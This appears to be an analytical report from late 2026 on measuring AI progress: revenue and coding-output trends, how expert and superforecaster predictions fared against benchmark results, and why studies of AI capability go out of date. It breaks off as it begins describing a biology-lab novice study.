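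According to Clubic, the share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The number of flaws on record has doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too. If AI were mainly finding trivial flaws, the share exploited should have fallen. This is some evidence that the new discoveries matter, though attackers also have AI and may be exploiting a larger share of minor flaws than before.

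The June figure is therefore good evidence that AI became useful for finding serious flaws on a large scale in the first half of 2026, but much weaker evidence that the models improved faster than before.

### Revenue

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can tune a model to a popular test, but customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. The price probably understates the model's value, because free and cheap open-weight models keep prices down.

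The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, and by September Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion, according to Todd.

Part of this acceleration may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

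The shift in revenue towards Anthropic, the faster-growing company, can't explain all of the acceleration, because Anthropic's own growth sped up in early 2026. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised rate of 81-fold. At its usual rate of tenfold a year, it would have grown by about 80%. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain the faster pace, because there was not enough compute to serve so many new customers. Anthropic now earns more than half of the two companies' combined revenue, so any further shift towards it will add less to their combined growth rate. If that rate goes well above tenfold a year, Anthropic's own growth will have to be the reason.

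The same growth in revenue can reflect quite different changes in AI capability, because revenue equals the amount of AI that customers use multiplied by the price. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in a year and use rises 80-fold, revenue rises 8-fold. Revenue could also rise 8-fold because use rose 8-fold at unchanged prices, or because customers moved to better and more expensive models.

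Revenue can also surge when steadily improving models become reliable enough to use. Anthropic's exceptional quarter came just after programmers found they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do sizeable projects alone. That model's ECI score was close to the existing trend, so sales could have surged without a sudden jump in ability.

Programmers can start using a new model the day it is released, but a hospital or a bank may need a year to approve it. Some of the revenue from today's models will therefore arrive when they are no longer at the frontier, and a slowdown in progress might take a while to show up in sales. Lewis's view that money is the least bad unit of AI progress is easier to accept for comparisons over several years than from one quarter to the next.

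### More code than software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra changes were not obviously worse. But developers told to double their output can also split their work into smaller pull requests, and a count would not reveal this.

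Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect on software releases as well as on coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The gap between 180% and 30% doesn't have to mean that AI or the people using it have failed, because making a program also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and getting approval to publish it. If coding takes 36% of the time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else, the whole job takes 77% of the original time (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), so the same people can release 30% more programs. Even if coding took no time, they could release only 56% more. On this account, better coding models alone would soon stop making much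 difference.

Downloads could also lag because users have limited time and may already have a program that does the job, so doubling the number of programs need not double the number of users. The extra releases may also be smaller or less useful than the ones people would have made anyway.

Huxiu reports that submissions to the main online archive for theoretical physics have also surged, rising by about 30% in a year after never rising by more than 8% in any earlier year in two decades. It adds that AI has not yet led a major discovery in physics.

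### GDP and employment

Todd notes that no large effect on GDP or employment had appeared by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. AI revenue is still small compared with the world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year. $100 billion of AI revenue is less than 0.1% of that.

Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but their use of it was also still limited. According to Todd, workers used AI's help on 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. If AI saved a fifth of the time on those tasks, it would save only about 1% of total working time. Economists would struggle to distinguish a gain of that size from a year's ordinary ups and downs, and some of it would go into longer breaks or work that official statistics don't count.

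The absence of a visible effect is therefore weak evidence against rapid progress. That evidence would become stronger if revenue kept growing 8-fold a year. AI companies' sales would then approach 1% of world output within a year or so, and it would be strange for customers to spend that much without any visible change in what they produced.

### Narrow models or slow organisations

There are two common explanations for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its economic effect. One is that models are good at a narrower range of work than benchmarks suggest. The other is that models are good enough, but companies take years to reorganise around them. A model given a whole job in a setting with no existing organisation to change should do well if the second explanation is right, but struggle if the first is.

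On that test, narrowness explains a good deal. The models Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work fell short of its standard for employees, and the agents that ran a café and a shop lost money, even though neither case required an existing organisation to change how it worked.

Physics shows that AI can be strong in only part of a field. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, collected unpublished problems that take leading researchers about a day each. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models could solve about 60% of them in September and that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the finished set. Huxiu puts Astra's result at 49 out of 50, for less than $3 a problem. Some of the difference may come from mistakes in the answer key, since Astra disagreed with several of the official answers and turned out to be right. But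 these problems all have definite answers. In quantum gravity, physicists disagree about what to ask, and the experiments that could settle a theory need machines far beyond current technology, so a model can produce consistent theories without anyone knowing whether they are true.

Slow organisations better explain other parts of the gap. A programmer whose code waits a week for approval gains little from writing it in an hour, however good the model is. Companies could shorten that wait by changing their rules, and new companies need not adopt those rules. Differences in adoption would also help explain why AI's effects appeared early in programming, where one person can install an agent and try it the same afternoon.

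The two explanations are hard to separate when the delay is a person checking the work. Companies need reviewers partly because models still make mistakes that automatic checks can't catch, so a review queue can reflect both the model's limits and the company's habits. Even in mathematics, with a computer to check every step, the Yang–Mills committee needed about a month to establish what OpenAI had proved. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, and faster models will lengthen the queue until they make fewer mistakes or get better at finding their own.

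## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In August 2025 Todd estimated that the best AI model would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, and he concluded in an October 2026 review that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

If a forecast proves too low, AI improved faster than the forecaster expected, but not necessarily faster than before, because the forecaster may have misjudged a steady trend.

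### How the largest panel works

Many of the forecasts in the review come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

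The panel answers five or six questions a month. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each person normally gives a median, which the result is as likely to be above as below, and a range that should contain the result half the time. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy.

A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened scores 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. For example, a person who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by saying 50%.

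Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the medians.

### Forecasts that were too low

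| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Public 50%, experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

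When the experts answered the FrontierMath question in mid-2025, the top score was 19%. Only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, but models passed 90% about a year after the forecasts.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the hard part of the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them.

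The question about AI time horizons was sent to forecasters on 20 April 2026, when the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while people were still answering. That figure almost matched the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026, which was still more than seven months away.

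The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

The 2054 estimate depends partly on the method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Different choices at either step can move the median. However, VentureBeat reported that the 2023 edition of the survey had given a similar answer, 27 years away, and no reasonable choice of curve is likely to account for an error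 of 28 years.

LEAP's experts made a closer forecast eight months later. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Their question was easier because substantial help also counted. AI had also reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by the time they answered.

OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems in 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's official result for 2027 will probably still be "no". The forecasting institute counts a problem as solved only when Clay accepts the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Clay took seven years to accept the only solution it has recognised so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*,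 Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 a chance of only 2% because of this rule. If the official result is "no", his Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, will be excellent despite OpenAI's announcement.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted most 2025 benchmark scores quite well. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, collected predictions from 421 people around the start of that year. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

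| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
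| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the top score to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench, so some people had better information than the second column suggests.)

These forecasters predicted a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026. The 2025 scores were therefore predictable to at least some people. The same group underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

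*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than has occurred. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later. A scenario of this kind is meant to be somewhat faster than its writers' median forecast.

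Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 37 months at the 65% pace, or after 32 months at 75%.

The average conceals large differences:

- The top score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%.
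- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, when the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two forecasters also found an error in their original graph of time horizons. Progress on time horizons ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace they had meant to show.

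Company leaders have made bolder claims, and several did not come true by their stated dates. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong. Three of the four came from executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code during 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce. The fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

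Todd nevertheless thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Both judgements can be right, since a prediction that comes true three months late is wrong on a scorecard but much closer than one that is decades out. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution about 20 months later. Amodei's claim about code looks worse, since in July 2026 Wiblin put Claude's share of the code at Anthropic itself at 80%. Musk's claim was even further off, because the best models couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November 2026.

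Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit for not assuming that better models would quickly transform the economy, but the prediction was fairly safe because economic totals rarely change much in 18 months.

### How the groups compare

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders came closest. The best evidence on superforecasters comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists in several fields, made predictions about AI progress, climate technology and weapons.

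The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Because AI did win gold, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both very poor. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

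However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had been settled. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters may be cautious about new technology in general, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is slow and less accurate when it is fast.

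Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds faster than the experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' rose 0.20, though both changes were small. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030.

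Superforecasters also predicted when AI would pass them on a forecasting benchmark. In a LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In a separate contest in summer 2026, ten professionals still finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

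### Where the errors came from

Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty about the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether it would last, so Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but small differences in a growth rate soon compound into large differences in the result.

Suppose that AI's time horizon is one hour today. Someone who uses METR's original doubling time of seven months will expect 3.3 hours after a year. If the true doubling time is 4.3 months, which is METR's later figure for models released since 2023, the horizon will be 6.9 hours. After *t* months, the forecast is too low by a factor of

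2^(*t*/4.3 − *t*/7)

The last two columns show what happens if the forecaster uses a growth rate halfway between the two.

| Time | Forecast with 7 months | True horizon | Too low by | Forecast with halfway rate | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 6.9 hours | 2.1 times | 4.8 hours | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 10.8 hours | 47.9 hours | nearly 4.5 times | 22.7 hours | 2.1 times |
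| 3 years | 35 hours | 331 hours | 9.4 times | 108 hours | 3.1 times |

The error from assuming a seven-month doubling time itself doubles about every 11 months, so after two years the forecast of AI capability is too low by a factor of four. The error looks smaller when measured in dates, since the forecaster expects the two-year result after 39 months instead of 24, a difference of 15 months.

By the same arithmetic, a doubling time of seven months would turn 1.5 hours on 20 April into 3.4 hours on 31 December 2026, which matches the median forecast of LEAP's experts. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 5.8 hours, close to Todd's 6. The experts may not have assumed seven months, but their median was no higher than if they had ignored the speed-up of 2024.

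The experts seem to have expected even slower growth in later years. Their median forecasts rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, so this isn't necessarily any one expert's view. But they suggest that many experts expected progress to fall below the trend soon, perhaps for the reasons behind the case for a slowdown.

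Another error came from reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it was more like a rise from 10% to 20%. If the rise to 4% took six months, a score that kept gaining two points every six months would reach 12% after another two years, while one that kept doubling every six months would reach 64%.

Forecasters also expected AI to solve problems with known answers long before it discovered anything new. Todd expected such a gap between FrontierMath and open problems, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. But models reached 94% on FrontierMath in the same month that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The gap may still exist in subjects where answers cannot be checked quickly.

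Sometimes the starting figure was already out of date. The AI Digest's survey gave people $4.7 billion as the companies' current revenue, but much of that estimate dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion assumed 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct December figure. The old baseline made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimating growth lowered it by a further factor of 1.4, so the two contributed nearly equally to the error.

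### Whether the next forecasts will also be too low

Many of the low forecasts were too low for the same reason, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and Millennium Prize problems all depend on mathematics or programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Five independent forecasts, each with an even chance of being too low, would all be too low only 3% of the time, but if all five depended entirely on how well reinforcement learning worked, they would all be too low half the time.

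An October review of forecasts for the end of 2026 will also overstate how often they were too low. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as a result exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, for example, may turn out to be too high, but it was still unresolved when the review appeared.

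Reviewers also choose which predictions to score. Todd and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* graded their own work, although they published many of their mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records the loudest claims, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be extreme, so its success rate of one in five is not a reliable estimate for AI forecasts in general.

A low forecast isn't always a bad one. For three of the five LEAP forecasts that Todd scored, the result fell within the stated range. If these were the usual LEAP ranges, which should contain half of all results, three out of five is about right. The other two forecasts are more notable because both were far too low.

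Forecasters' accuracy about the next year or two is weak evidence of whether they are right about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on risks over the rest of the century. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But that rule works only while the trend lasts, and in early 2024 it would have missed the speed-up.

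Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so their past errors are a poor guide to future ones. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and made their predicted dates for automated programming more than a year earlier.

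Such corrections can go too far. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to AI research was behind the pace of *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of this below 4%. They all now expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

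METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. But the 1.7 figure depends on METR's uncertain guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. If AI's real share is much smaller, forecasters will have overestimated progress at the end of 2026, after underestimating it in 2025.

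## Why assessments of AI capabilities go out of date

An accurate test of an AI model can still mislead, because it describes one model on one date and people keep reading the results after better models appear. Researchers often make this worse by testing a model that is already old and then writing about "AI" in general.

### Old models in new research

Several groups have measured the age of the models in published research. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical papers, in which the newest model tested was typically 14.2 months old at publication. For 94% of the papers, newer models were already available. Gabashvili's own sample covers 1,845 publications from medicine and other fields. Of those from 2026 that tested a model with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did.

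Slow peer review explains only part of this. Of the journal articles about a model that had been superseded by the time of publication, 81% reached the journal when the successor was already available. Most of these articles would still have described a superseded model even if journals had reviewed every paper in a day.

The delay is longest for the most rigorous studies. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 medical papers. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Across all the papers, the average time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

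Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the use of outdated models in randomised trials more to the choice of model than to the length of the trials. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. But that comparison includes only 22 trials, and slow trials are more likely to be excluded from it because their model family is discontinued before they finish. Half of the trials didn't specify a version, so a study that mentions only "ChatGPT" may have used a newer model than its assigned date suggests.

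*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap in ability instead of months. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test. At 14 points a year, that is nine months of progress. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

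Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the gap is growing by about 4 points a year. This can happen even if researchers have not become slower. A nine-month delay added 4.5 points to the gap when the frontier was rising by 6 points a year, and it adds 10.5 points at 14 a year. The speed-up of 2024 is therefore one reason why assessments now date faster.

### Reading a finding years later

Findings become more outdated after publication. Suppose someone reads in December 2026 about a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 22 months earlier, in February 2025. If time horizons double every seven months, the frontier horizon has since grown by a factor of about 9 (2^(22/7)). If they double every 4.3 months, as METR later estimated, it has grown by a factor of about 35 (2^(22/4.3)).

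The finding is still true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the factors of 9 and 35 don't measure its error, because few findings are proportional to the length of task a model can complete. The table uses METR's curve, with the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how often a model would complete a task that takes a person two hours.

| Model | Time horizon | Success on a two-hour task |
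|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 37% |
| Frontier 22 months later, doubling every 7 months | 7.4 hours | 68% |
| Frontier 22 months later, doubling every 4.3 months | 29 hours | 83% |

When a model's horizon becomes 35 times as long, its success rate a little more than doubles. The time AI saves may change even less, because faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of a programmer's job.

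### Scores that understate what AI can do

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model can easily score below its ability, but it can score above it only through luck, cheating or having seen the answers in training. A score from weak elicitation is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

The forecasting site Metaculus ran 65 bots that shared a prompt but used different models or research tools. In its *FutureEval Spring Results*, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 at the standard setting. All eight models that Metaculus compared in this way did better with more reasoning.

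In a mathematics test from October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Astra's score of seven was accurate for that setup and budget, but it was not the most the model could achieve.

Papers often omit details that readers need to interpret their results. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. Small losses in performance can also compound. If nine choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, only 39% remains (0.9^9).

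Even a test that gets the best performance out of public models gives only a lower bound on what AI companies' best models can do. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic had an unreleased model that was stronger than Claude Fable 5.2. This hardly matters for choosing software today, but it matters for any claim that no AI can do a particular task.

Saturation also hides progress, and it can happen quickly. METR expanded its set of time-horizon tasks in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called them "nearly saturated".

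Many papers also draw conclusions far broader than their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. In the October mathematics test, every answer from a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that summer, had major errors. Someone who tested only that system might have concluded that AI couldn't do research mathematics, in the same week that Astra solved seven of the problems.

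### Developers who were slower with AI

METR ran its best-known productivity trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

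The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

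- The programmers were too optimistic about how much AI would help.
- They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were already fast.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- It lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

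The paper appeared in July 2025, so its results were hardly out of date at publication. It included the caveat that future models might well speed up programmers in the same setting.

METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who gained most, though the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck.

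METR thinks the true time savings were larger, because AI had become so popular that it undermined the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks and 90% on three others of the same length, the average saving is 34%, but a programmer who submits only the first seven will appear to save 10%. Some people declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

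The update is a good reason to stop quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools, but it doesn't provide a reliable new figure. METR considers its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, and the tools it tested are now about a year old too.

People can also misreport an update. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, describes the estimate for the original programmers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

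### AI against human forecasters

In "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", an essay published on 31 July 2025, the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville argued that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and suspected that language models were the wrong tool because they rarely produced new insights.

The evidence at the time supported this view. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions and found that the best appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

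Metaculus had also been comparing a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). A score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', for example 57% instead of 70%. The table shows the average scores.

| Contest | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
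|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The bots' two worst results were the last two before de Neufville's essay. The decline may have been chance, because the intervals overlap, but nothing in the series suggested that the bots would almost catch up within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

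De Neufville changed his mind in August 2026, though he still thought his old verdict had probably been right at the time. By then, models had solved open mathematical problems, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that they couldn't produce new insights. He also thought judgement mattered less in forecasting than he had once believed. People often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, but an AI agent can do a week's research in half an hour. An agent from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has some stake in the conclusion.

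Later results mostly support his new view. Metaculus ran its spring contest from January to April, and Wilson's analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), came out in September. In that contest, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Wilson reports that only four did in the summer contest, whose results were published in December.

There are still doubts about how complete the reversal is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models, so the human side of a comparison can go out of date too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that databases can settle many of the benchmark's questions, and that AI systems may be copying prediction-market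 prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus avoids part of the problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells. About half could use the internet but not AI models. The others could also use frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

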